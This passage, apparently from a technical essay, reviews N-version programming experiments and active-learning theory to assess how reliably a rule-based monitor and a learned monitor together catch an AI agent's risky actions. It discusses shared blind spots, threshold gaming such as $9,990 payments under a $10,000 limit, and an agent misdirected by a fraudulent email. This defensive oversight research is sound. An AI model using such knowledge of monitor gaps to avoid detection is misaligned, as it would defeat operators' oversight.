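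Comparing the outputs of versions 3 and 25 would have missed at most the 94 failures they shared. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results: the launch decision, the fifteen conditions and 225 intermediate values. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 differed from the reference program's, or if the program crashed. Two versions that failed on the same input could have got different results wrong, and comparing all 241 would have revealed that. If only the launch decisions had been compared, two versions that both got the decision wrong would always have agreed, because the decision is yes-or-no, like a monitor's verdict.

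### How separate people made the same mistake

The programs contained 45 faults between them, and about half involved more than one program. One of these shared faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points lie on a line if the angle is 180 degrees, or if it is zero because the other two points are in the same direction. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

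Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons give the same result, but with limited precision they can differ in borderline cases. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but there were only eight inputs on which it made two or more of them fail.

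In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced failures in independently written programs to the code and found that apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs. They attribute this to special cases in the input that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. An operator therefore can't read two monitors, see that they have little in common, and conclude that they will fail on different inputs.

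### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that N-version programming is a rigorous process, and that Knight and Leveson's experiment had only measured the quality of a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed his own published definition, which was to have people write versions independently. Although they hadn't imposed a single development method, the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The figure was 27% in an experiment by Kelly at UCLA, though Knight and Leveson concede that those test cases may have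 been chosen for their difficulty.

The critics also called 200 test cases far too few. The reply explains that programs had to pass the 200 cases to enter the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. It also cites a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. This could be because the people who write tests overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

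Another dispute concerned the experiment's realism. The specification was six pages long, and students wrote the programs alone as a class project. In a later UCLA experiment, paid students worked in pairs through a summer from a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both programs were tiny by industrial standards and that neither experiment used professional teams. Much of the longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They added that one of their own participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program had failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

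The UCLA group reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting its programs, and took this as a contrary result. But counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, as the cosine mistake shows, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the group had tested for independence. Their reply is convincing on this point. It can't show that a stricter process would make no difference, because nobody had run a controlled comparison, and they ask for one in the reply.

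Joseph's objection to the definition of failure matters more for monitors than it did in the original dispute. He argued that a set of versions gives a wrong output only if several of them make similar errors, since dissimilar errors leave the voter without a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and reported that voting on each of the 241 results separately had left their findings unchanged. Producing no answer is surely a failure for an aircraft in flight. But if a person is standing by to review mismatches, two different wrong answers are a good outcome, because the mismatch triggers a review.

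### The NASA program and its repeat in Hong Kong

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger experiment, sponsored by NASA. Kelly, one of the critics, was part of the research group. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program that calculates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the failures in this experiment were not independent either. Even so, combining versions greatly reduced failures, with groups of three failing on about 0.02% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for single versions.

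The important outputs of this program were numbers with many possible values, so two versions could both be wrong and still give different answers. To check whether wrong answers did differ, Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, ran 17 versions on 500 random cases and compared the three most critical numbers. They used the versions from before certification, which still had more of their faults. In 15 of the cases, eight versions returned the same wrong answer, so comparing those eight would have shown no disagreement.

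The best evidence for the critics comes from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong each wrote a version of the NASA program from a corrected specification. Thirty of the versions never failed in 100,000 random tests. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made more than two fail. All 57 joint failures involved version 34, whose programmers had hard-coded some results to suit a particular test case. In the NASA experiment, which ran 920,746 tests, as many as eight versions had failed on the same input. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stable specification, better training of programmers and a cleaner procedure.

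Cai and colleagues don't compare the 57 with what independence would predict, but their counts allow it. Multiplying the failure rates gives about 63, so joint failures were roughly as common as chance alone would make them. The figures for single pairs differ widely, both here and in the missile experiment:

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
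| Knight and Leveson, 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Knight and Leveson, 25 and 3 | 97 and 2,297 | 94 | 0.2 |
| Knight and Leveson, 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 |
| Cai and colleagues, 22 and 34 | 618 and 1,351 | 25 | 8 |
| Cai and colleagues, 29 and 34 | 2,760 and 1,351 | 32 | 37 |
| Cai and colleagues, 22 and 29 | 618 and 2,760 | 0 | 17 |

In the first row, version 8 failed only when version 20 also failed. In the last row, two versions that failed hundreds or thousands of times never failed together, because different conditions triggered their faults. Littlewood and Miller had shown that this better-than-independent behaviour was possible in theory. This is one pair, and only four of the Hong Kong versions failed at all, so the experiment can't show how often to expect it. But it is evidence that failures don't have to overlap as much as Knight and Leveson found.

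### Coding agents repeat the missile experiment

Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. Each of 23 models, running in one of five agent systems, attempted the program in three programming languages, for 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case entry test and were then run on a million random inputs. As before, a program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from a reference program's.

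Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, whereas the expected number would be 115.36 if the programs failed independently. The excess looks milder than in 1986, mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of overlaps expected by chance. Among the Rust programs, there were 419 such inputs against an expected 4.91, and among the Pascal programs there were 419 against an expected 2.70.

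Most of the overlap came from one geometric calculation. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large, so the program reports that the points don't fit when they do. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That may be fair for a different condition about angles, which could be read two ways, but the circle error looks more like a mathematical mistake, similar to the students' error about points on a line.

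Changing the programming language or the agent did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Because the programs in such a pair always failed together, comparing their outputs could reveal an error only when their wrong outputs differed.

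Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very poor program, without which the mean for single programs would have been about 173. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures except those the programs shared. Reviewing an agent's action only when the two monitors disagree has the same limit, because it misses the errors they share.

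### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both missile experiments depend on a single specification, so one awkward circle calculation can dominate the result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five languages, from three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then looked at which of the remaining tests each of the other solutions failed.

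On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of faulty solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share rose to about 72%. The baseline treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, as the models of difficulty would predict. Shared failures make comparing the programs less useful to the same extent, whatever their cause.

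Majority voting raised reliability, the share of cases in which every test for a problem passed, from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if failures had been independent. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five achieved 44%, compared with 27% and 24% for groups drawn from a single model. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

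The partner's quality also mattered. The best combination of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Vouk and McAllister had found the same with the NASA versions. When versions differed considerably in reliability, the best one alone did better than any of the schemes for combining them. Voting can therefore make the result less reliable than the best program alone. Sending mismatches to a competent reviewer avoids that problem, but the reviewer then spends time on the weaker program's errors.

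Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Different failure patterns still help a reviewer because they create mismatches. But a count of mismatches on one set of tests may not hold on another, because an input that directly exposes the shared mistake could make all the solutions that share it fail at once.

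None of the twelve models was among the strongest available, and the stronger ones in the set overlapped less with the others. Newer models may therefore do better than these did. But contest problems have exact specifications and one correct answer, which should make independence easier to achieve than in most real work.

### What carries over to a pair of monitors

All these programs attempted the same calculation, most of them in much the same way. A list of rules and a trained model differ far more. A programmer who types the wrong variable name into a rule makes a mistake that has no counterpart in the model, so simple slips like this should rarely coincide with the model's errors. In this respect, the figures for pairs of programs probably overstate how often the two monitors would be wrong together.

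The largest overlaps, though, came from misconceptions about the problem. Students at two universities misunderstood when three points lie on a line, and agents built on different companies' models chose the wrong circle in three programming languages. The equivalent for monitors is a shared idea of what is dangerous. Suppose one employee writes the rules and another writes the instructions for the learned monitor, and both start from the same list of bad outcomes: deleted files, leaked passwords, unauthorised payments. Neither monitor is then likely to check for a false statement to the police, however differently they work. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the common specification of causing common mistakes in N-version programming, but that no known published study tests this. An operator therefore has no ready figure for how many more dangerous actions both monitors will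 miss because they share a list.

Many operators will find it convenient to have a language model write the rules. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by the same model shared more failures than programs written by different models, and that changing the language the model wrote in helped much less than changing the model. They compared programs only with other programs, so their results apply here only by analogy. But a rule set written by a model and a monitor that runs on the same model may overlook the same dangers, even though they look like different methods. It would be safer to have a person or a different model write the rules.

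## Experiments comparing written checks with program comparison

The missile experiments compared programs only with other programs, but a rule-based monitor doesn't repeat the agent's work. Its counterparts in ordinary code are self-checks, also called assertions or run-time checks. For example, a program that calculates an angle might contain a line that raises an alarm if the result is below 0 or above 180 degrees. Experiments comparing such checks with the use of a second program are a close precedent for pairing rules with a separately built judge.

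### Twenty-four students write checks

For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall hired 24 graduate students to write checks for eight of the missile programs, three students per program. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the program's code and added more. The researchers compared the checks with two-version and three-version voting on 100,000 new inputs.

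The students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some wrote checks that could have caught an error but put them in the wrong place in the program, so the checks missed it. Other checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the specification alone were less effective than the same checks combined with ones the students added after reading the code. An operator who writes rules from a list of forbidden outcomes, without reading transcripts of what the agent does, is like the students before they saw the code.

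Checks and voting found the same number of faults, which Bishop gives as 18 out of 27, but not the same faults. The two sets must therefore have shared between nine and 17 faults, so using both methods would have found between 19 and 27, which is one to nine more than either method found alone.

The checks exposed some faults that a comparison of 28 versions (the original 27 and one more) on a million inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the checks' access to the program's internal state. Voting compares only final results, so it cannot reveal a wrong intermediate value that leaves the final result unchanged.

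Rules can also check an agent's intermediate steps. When the agent in the earlier example changed the supplier's account number in the vendor database and then paid, the rules passed the payment because it matched the record. A rule that flags any change the agent makes to a bank account number would have caught the problem one step earlier, without analyzing the fraudulent email. But the rule's author would have to know that the agent could write to the database, which is easier to learn from the agent's tools and transcripts than from a policy on payments.

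A written check that caught a fault did so consistently, whereas voting caught only some of the failures that the same fault caused. A check depends only on whether the fault breaks the written condition, but voting also depends on what the other versions do with that input. One detected failure may be enough for someone repairing a program to find the fault, but an operator who wants to stop bad payments has to catch every one. The consistency of checks is therefore an advantage for the operator, even though the two methods caught equal numbers of faults.

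### Majority votes and plain mismatches

The result for voting also depends on what counts as a detection. Bishop points out that the 1990 experiment required a successful majority vote, so a fault could go undetected when two of the three versions shared an error or all three were wrong in different ways.

In a project on reactor-protection programs, researchers used a more generous procedure, analyzing all three programs after any discrepancy. They also retested the programs after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier ones had masked. They found 31 of 33 faults this way. Of the other two, one was a small error within the permitted tolerance and the other may not have been a fault. Comparison also revealed a fault shared by programs that the project had considered perfect. The acceptance test had missed it because the test itself was incorrect.

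Sending every split verdict to a person is closer to the reactor project's procedure than to a majority vote, which is a point in its favour. But the programs shared a specification and a task, so the result of 31 out of 33 doesn't predict how well two monitors would do.

A related experiment suggests that other methods are worth combining with checks and comparison. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared run-time assertions and voting with testing, code reading, and automatic data-flow analysis. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a University of California, Irvine, dissertation on the same five techniques, reports that most of the faults it examined were detected by only one technique. It also warns that voting is no substitute for testing. An operator who relies on disagreements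 between two untested monitors to reveal their weaknesses would be making that substitution.

### A check that was really a second program

One of the 24 students took the unusual approach of writing a check by rewriting the whole program with a different algorithm and comparing the two outputs. The comparison caught 13 of 80 failures and missed the other 67 because both programs failed identically.

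The student had chosen a different algorithm and still missed 84% of the failures. This is only one case, but it shows that a check can look independent and add little. The same could happen with a rule that checks the agent's invoice total by recalculating it. If the rule's author and the agent both apply sales tax to an exempt item, their totals will match but be wrong. Comparing the payment with the total printed on the supplier's invoice would avoid that mistake, because the comparison doesn't repeat the calculation.

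### When two correct programs disagree

Comparing programs can also raise an alarm when neither program has made a mistake. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that this can happen whenever programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, because no one can then guarantee that separately written programs will reach the same decision.

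Suppose a payment covers three items at €2,976.19 each, the exchange rate is 1.12 dollars to the euro, and only payments under $10,000 go through automatically. One program converts each item to dollars, rounds it to $3,333.33, and adds the three to get $9,999.99, so it passes the payment. Another adds the items before converting and gets $9,999.9984, which rounds to $10,000.00, so it flags the payment. Both programs are correct unless the specification specifies when to round.

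Greater precision makes such cases rarer but doesn't remove them. Telling each program to treat any total within a dollar of the limit as borderline doesn't help either, because the same rounding difference can make the programs disagree about whether a total near $9,999.00 is borderline.

A more reliable solution is to make the programs agree on the number before either acts on it. Bishop describes cross-check points, where programs vote on a value at each key decision. However, every such point forces the designs to be more alike. Two monitors that use the same agreed dollar amount will not disagree because of rounding, but an error in that amount will affect both.

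Many industrial systems can tolerate the problem. When a reactor is at the edge of its safe range, it is acceptable either to shut it down or to leave it running, and a disagreement only causes a short delay until conditions change. Airbus flight controls ignore small differences between two computers' outputs. An agent's payment, by contrast, will be for the same amount an hour later, so someone has to settle a borderline disagreement or write a rule for settling it.

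Monitors with cut-off scores have a version of this problem that is probably more common than rounding errors. Suppose the rules flag payments of $10,000 or more, and the learned monitor flags anything that scores 70 or above. Only the learned monitor flags a $9,990 payment that scores 71, and only the rules flag a $10,010 payment that scores 69. The two payments are nearly the same, and if slightly rewording the question can move the score by two points, the first split might not recur. One monitor is still wrong about each payment, but the split mainly reflects where somebody set the two cut-offs, so it gives the reviewer little evidence about which monitor to believe.

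The reviewer should therefore see the amount and the score as well as the two verdicts. A payment that the rules pass deserves attention sooner if its score is 98 than if it is 71. Discarding all borderline disagreements would be unwise, since a thief who knows about a $10,000 limit has good reason to ask for $9,990. Some disagreements involve checks that have no borderline cases, such as whether an account number matches the one on file.

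### Run-time checks against second programs

The 1990 experiment had one specification and eight programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used more than 2.5 million programs from the Online Judge, a website that automatically marks people's solutions to set problems. With these programs, van der Meulen could measure how much a written check and a second program each reduce undetected failures.

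For three problems about numbers, he tried plausibility checks, which test whether an answer is believable, and self-consistency checks, which test whether a program's answers fit together. Among programs that failed on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 inputs, adding a check divided the rate of undetected failures by between one (no improvement) and four, with an average below two for every check. On the problem where he made a direct comparison, comparing outputs with a second program divided the rate by about a hundred. Some checks did almost nothing, and he found no way to predict which ones would help. The two kinds of check caught different failures, so using both worked better than using either alone.

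A fourth problem shows where the two methods differ. A program must turn a string of letters into a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, by inserting as few letters as possible. It prints the number of letters inserted and the resulting string. The written checks test, among other things, that the result is a palindrome, that deleting letters from it can give back the original string, and that its length matches the stated number of insertions. They don't test whether fewer insertions would have been enough. The outputs below are illustrations.

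| Input | First program | Second program | Which is wrong | Checks on the first program | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 aba | 1 bab | Neither | Pass | Mismatch |
| aab | 2 aabaa | 1 baab | First | Pass | Mismatch |
| aab | 2 aabaa | 2 aabaa | Both | Pass | Match |
| abc | 2 abdcba | 2 abdcba | Both | Flag | Match |

In the first row, both answers are correct, so the mismatch is a false alarm, this time not caused by rounding. In the second, comparison catches an error that the checks miss. In the third, both methods miss the error. In the last, the programs give the same wrong answer, so comparison misses the error, but the checks catch it because "abdcba" isn't a palindrome.

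On this problem too, the checks reduced undetected failures by a factor of only one to three, while comparison with a second program reduced them much more. These figures leave out false alarms like the one in the first row, which would take up a reviewer's time.

The gains were small mainly because of what the conditions covered, not because the checks were poorly programmed. More than a hundred people wrote versions of the palindrome checks, and their versions were on average almost as effective as a correct one, although this average is slightly too favorable because van der Meulen had first removed versions that raised false alarms on more than 10% of inputs for any program.

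An improvement to the program can even make a check less useful. Van der Meulen describes a program meant to calculate (n + 2)(n − 2), with a check that the answer is no more than n². For n = 5 the right answer is 21. A faulty program returns 27, and the check catches it because 27 is more than 25. After a change, the program returns 23, which is closer to the right answer but passes the check. Similarly, an agent that used to overpay by thousands of dollars might improve until it overpays by hundreds. If the only rule on amounts is the $10,000 limit, the rule may then catch fewer of the agent's overpayments.

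The hundredfold gain from a second program is not evidence that a learned monitor would help as much, because the monitor only gives a yes-or-no verdict on the agent's work. A second agent that used the same invoice to prepare the payment separately would be more comparable to a second program.

These experiments also compare a check with a second program without measuring how well the two work together. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 inputs. A check that catches half of its failures leaves 1 undetected failure in 2,000 inputs, and a second program that catches 99% of them leaves 1 in 100,000. If the two methods miss failures independently, using both leaves 1 in 200,000. But the check might catch all of the failures that the second program misses, or none of them, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 1 in 100,000. Narrowing that range would require running the check on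 the failures that the two programs share.

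## Choosing what to examine by committee disagreement

Engineers compared programs to find faults, while machine-learning researchers have used disagreement to decide which cases a person should label. A label is the right answer for one case, such as "risky" or "harmless", and it takes effort for someone to work out. In active learning, the learning program selects which cases the person labels instead of taking them at random. An operator who sends split verdicts to a reviewer is doing something similar, so this research is the closest thing to a theory of using splits to choose what to review.

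### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the best-known method in *Query by Committee* (1992). It starts from a few labelled cases and considers all the models of some chosen type that get every one of them right. This set of surviving models is the version space. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an even number of models at random from the version space. These form the committee.
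2. Run unlabelled cases past the committee until one divides it in half.
3. Ask a person for the label of that case.
4. Discard every model that got the case wrong, and pick a new committee from the rest.

Their simplest example is a game of guessing a hidden number, which can also be described with payments. Suppose a manager approves payments below an unwritten limit somewhere between $0 and $10,000. Each model is a guess at the limit. If she has approved a payment of $2,000 and refused one of $6,000, the remaining guesses lie between those amounts. The method picks two of them at random, say $3,100 and $4,700. These disagree about a payment of $4,000, so the method asks her about that one. They agree about payments of $1,000 and $9,000, which her earlier decisions already settle.

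If every question halves the range, ten answers narrow it to about $10. Ten payments chosen at random would leave a range of about $1,700 on average, because most of them fall where the answer is already known. In general, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of labels when a committee chooses the cases, but only in inverse proportion to that number with random selection.

The drawback is that good models rarely disagree. Seung and colleagues note that the time needed to find a case that divides the committee grows as the inverse of the error rate, so a committee that errs once in a thousand cases has to look through about a thousand to find a useful one. This search time matters less for two monitors, which have to check every action anyway.

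### Vote entropy

Vote entropy measures how divided a committee is. If a share p of the members vote to flag a case, then

vote entropy = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The result, in bits, is zero when all members agree and one when they split evenly. If one member in five votes to flag, p is 0.2 and the result is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits.

| Committee | Votes to flag | Vote entropy (bits) |
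|---|---|---|
| Two members | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| Two members | 1 | 1 |
| Five members | 0 or 5 | 0 |
| Five members | 1 or 4 | 0.72 |
| Five members | 2 or 3 | 0.97 |

A committee of five can rank cases by how contested they are, but a committee of two can't, because every split gets the maximum disagreement score. That score can also overstate how much the models in the version space disagree. If 10% of them would flag an action, two picked at random will split on it 18% of the time, even though 90% agree. This is another reason to rank splits by the learned monitor's score.

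### The proof for a committee of two

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed the two-member version in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. They proved that if each question yields at least a fixed amount of information on average, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε. The number of unlabelled cases the algorithm must search grows roughly as 1/ε. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many cases, but only a fixed number of extra labels. They also showed that perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, satisfy the condition if the cases and the possible models are spread out almost evenly.

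The algorithm stops once the committee has agreed on enough cases in a row. With a target error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, it would stop after ten labels if the committee agreed on about the next 900 cases. This seems to justify trusting two monitors that have agreed for a long time.

Disagreement is informative in the committee because both members are random draws from the models that fit the labels so far, and the proof assumes that the truth is a draw from the same pool. The chance that the two members disagree therefore equals the chance that a given member disagrees with the truth. A rule set and a language model are not drawn from a shared pool, and we have no reason to think that the real boundary between risky and harmless actions is either. If neither monitor is sensitive to false statements to the police, they can agree on any number of such statements and both be wrong.

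The proof also requires that the labels always be correct and that the learner know, at least to within a constant factor, how likely each model was at the start. Freund and colleagues left the case of wrong labels as an open problem.

They also show that a question can be highly informative without helping much. Suppose the manager has one secret limit for payments and another for refunds. A program that makes up its own questions could ask only about payments and gain a full bit each time without reducing its errors on refunds. Query by committee avoids this because it takes its questions from ordinary traffic, which contains both.

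### Learners that read different features

Co-testing is the closest method to using a pair of unlike monitors. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) describes it for problems where the features divide into separate "views", such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. Co-testing trains one learner on each view from a few labelled cases, then runs both on all the unlabelled ones. A person labels one of the cases on which the learners conflict, both learners retrain, and the process repeats. At least one learner is wrong in every conflict, so each label reveals a mistake.

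In one experiment, co-testing was used to pick out course home pages among 1,042 web pages. It began with six labels, added 175 more, and reached 98% accuracy. Two methods in which the learners trained each other on unlabelled pages stayed at about 95%, even with 180 labels. In another experiment, on recognising advertisements among 3,279 images, co-testing beat random selection at all 19 points of comparison. But it was significantly better than query-by-bagging, which builds a committee by resampling the training data, at only one.

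The largest gains came on 33 difficult tasks of extracting an item, such as a phone number, from web pages. One learner's rules searched forward from the top of the page, and the other's searched backward from the bottom. Each method started with two random labeled examples and selected up to 18 more to be labeled.

| Method | Tasks with a perfect rule, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Co-testing, "aggressive" choice of conflict | 30 |
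| Co-testing, random choice of conflict | 28 |
| Query-by-bagging | 12 |
| Random selection | 7 |

The aggressive version used a third view, the item's format, to find pages where both extracted strings looked wrong. Asking about one such page was enough in 11 tasks, compared with four when the program chose a conflict at random. This method doesn't work for two monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts, because when the verdicts differ, one of them is right.

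Co-testing failed on three tasks because one view was much less accurate than the other. Most disagreements were mistakes by the weaker learner, and labelling them helped neither learner, since the stronger one was already right and the weaker one could not improve. A rule set with many false alarms would similarly fill a review queue with its own mistakes.

A more basic problem with applying these results is that a rule set covering only some dangers looks like what Muslea and colleagues call a "weak" view. A learner can use a weak view only to learn something broader or narrower than the real target. A phone number's format is weak because fax numbers share it, and a rule set looks weak because "pays the wrong account" is narrower than "risky". Muslea and colleagues did not count disagreements with a weak view as conflicts, because they are so frequent that they would overwhelm the rest.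 The experiments therefore support reviewing disagreements between two fairly complete monitors more than those between a complete monitor and a partial one. In co-testing, the weak view broke ties and helped to choose among the conflicts. An operator could use rules the same way, by running two learned monitors on different inputs and using the rules to choose which of their disagreements a person sees first.

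### When agreement limits error

The rate of disagreement on risky actions is also an upper bound on each monitor's miss rate, provided that the two monitors' misses are conditionally independent and neither monitor misses more than half of the risky actions. With miss rates m1 and m2, the monitors disagree on a share m1 + m2 − 2·m1·m2 of risky actions. In the earlier example of 100 risky actions, they disagree on 42%, which is above the rules' miss rate of 40% and the learned monitor's 10%.

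The ceiling applies only if the two monitors' misses are independent. When the rules still missed 40% of risky actions, but these included every one that the learned monitor missed, the two disagreed on 30% of risky actions.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved a stronger result in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). In co-training, two learners with separate views of the data train on each other's answers. The proof assumes that the views are conditionally independent given the true class, so only the class connects them. If the learners mostly agree on unlabelled data, both must be tracking the class, and their disagreement rate limits how often each can be wrong. A few labels are then enough to match the learners' answers to the classes.

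The theorem requires that, for each class, when one learner predicts it, the other agrees more than half the time. This condition will usually fail when risky actions are rare. In the earlier set of 100,000 actions, the rules flag 2,058, and the learned monitor flags only 154 of those, or 7.5%. The theorem therefore gives no limit on how many risky actions either monitor misses, even though the example makes the monitors conditionally independent. The overall split rate of 6.8% doesn't give a useful limit either, because when only one action in a thousand is risky, a monitor that passed everything would be wrong just 0.1% of the time.

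Dasgupta and colleagues describe the independence assumption as "at best only approximately true in practice". Muslea and colleagues report that Abney later extended the ceiling to weakly dependent views, but they criticize the definition of weak dependence for lacking an intuitive explanation of what it means in practice. Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced the assumption with a much weaker one, called expansion, and proved that co-training can succeed under it. But an operator cannot use that result to work out how many risky actions two agreeing monitors have missed.

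### Informative is not the same as dangerous

When the two monitors disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the reviewer's label will correct one of them. That is enough for active learning, which uses labels to improve later predictions. The reviewer's more immediate job is to stop the action if it is harmful. When the reviewer approves the supplier's late fee, the operator learns that a rule needs an exception, but the review hasn't prevented any loss.

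Selecting actions by vote entropy can skip the cases where a person's answer is most in doubt. In the example, a split has a vote entropy of one bit and a double flag has zero, so this method would choose splits over double flags. But 35% of double flags are risky, compared with only 0.6% of splits. Calculating entropy from those shares instead of the votes gives about 0.93 bits of uncertainty for a double flag and 0.05 for a split.

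Vote entropy gives the wrong result here because it weights the two votes equally and doesn't account for how rare risky actions are. Neither kind of entropy accounts for the stakes. A wrong payment of $48 counts the same as one of $48,000, and a missed theft counts the same as a needless delay.

Recent work with language models gives some support to using disagreement to find errors. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tested text classifiers on maintenance, safety and recall reports, where one event can have several records. Disagreement between records affected 11.3% of the test cases. Selecting cases by disagreement caught more of a model's errors than selecting the same number by low confidence, at every review budget from 1% to 30%. This is encouraging for monitors that check an action against different sources. However, the task had balanced classes, and the paper warns that the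 result does not estimate the yield of screening in service.

### Splits that more labels do not settle

In query by committee, every member agrees with every past label, so the committee can't disagree again about a case that a person has labelled. A fixed rule set doesn't learn from labels, so if a reviewer approves a late fee in March, the rule will still flag the next one in April. Co-testing has the same problem with cases that a learner gets wrong even after training on the correct label, which Muslea and colleagues call "unfixable mistakes". When the data are noisy, they recommend against choosing the conflicts on which both learners are most confident, since those may be mostly noise.

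A learned monitor can also cause the same unhelpful disagreement repeatedly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms that language models raised when they reviewed another model's work. A keyword search attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to the reviewing model's own training, and in 136 of those the model had flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. A monitor whose training ended before a payment service launched might flag every payment that uses it, and reviewing those flags would stop being useful after the first few.

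Sometimes the records are wrong. *The record is part of the task* also includes an audit of 168 cases in which a model's reading of a technician's text didn't match the label derived from the transaction record. In 126 of them the text and the transaction contradicted each other, only 35 were model errors, and the other seven were other kinds of fault. Someone reviewing split verdicts on payments should expect to find many outdated addresses and duplicate vendor entries. These records are worth fixing, but retraining a monitor on them would teach it the wrong thing.

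Other cases are contested because the question has no agreed answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the texts language models disagree on tend to be those human coders also disagree on, and that clearer instructions reduced disagreement in both groups. It proposes having people review the texts that models disagree on to find ambiguities in the instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses the same signal to choose where experts focus when revising a codebook, the written guide to labelling.

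For an operator, this suggests counting disagreements by type. If the monitors keep disagreeing about whether an agent may promise a customer a refund, and two reviewers also give different answers, deciding the company's policy will help more than further reviews.

### A test of predicted disagreement

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, compared disagreement with other ways of choosing what a person should judge. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. A selection rule then chose a few aspects for a person to judge, and a statistical model combined both sets of judgements to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

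One of the rules predicted how far the language model's rating of each aspect would differ from the reviewer's, and chose the aspects with the largest predicted gap. With two aspects chosen per paper, the average prediction error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than with the best simple rule. Choosing aspects at random raised the error by about as much. For comparison, the average error was about 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's ratings alone and 0.48 with all ten human judgements.

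The better rule scores each aspect by multiplying two quantities:

value of asking = (effect on the final score)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI's ratings don't explain)

A large gap between the AI and the person doesn't by itself make either quantity large. If a model always rates clarity two points higher than reviewers do, it disagrees with them every time, but you can get their rating by subtracting two points, without asking anyone. Similarly, once a reviewer has approved two hundred of the late-fee splits, the next one is predictable, and the operator can expect to learn almost nothing from it.

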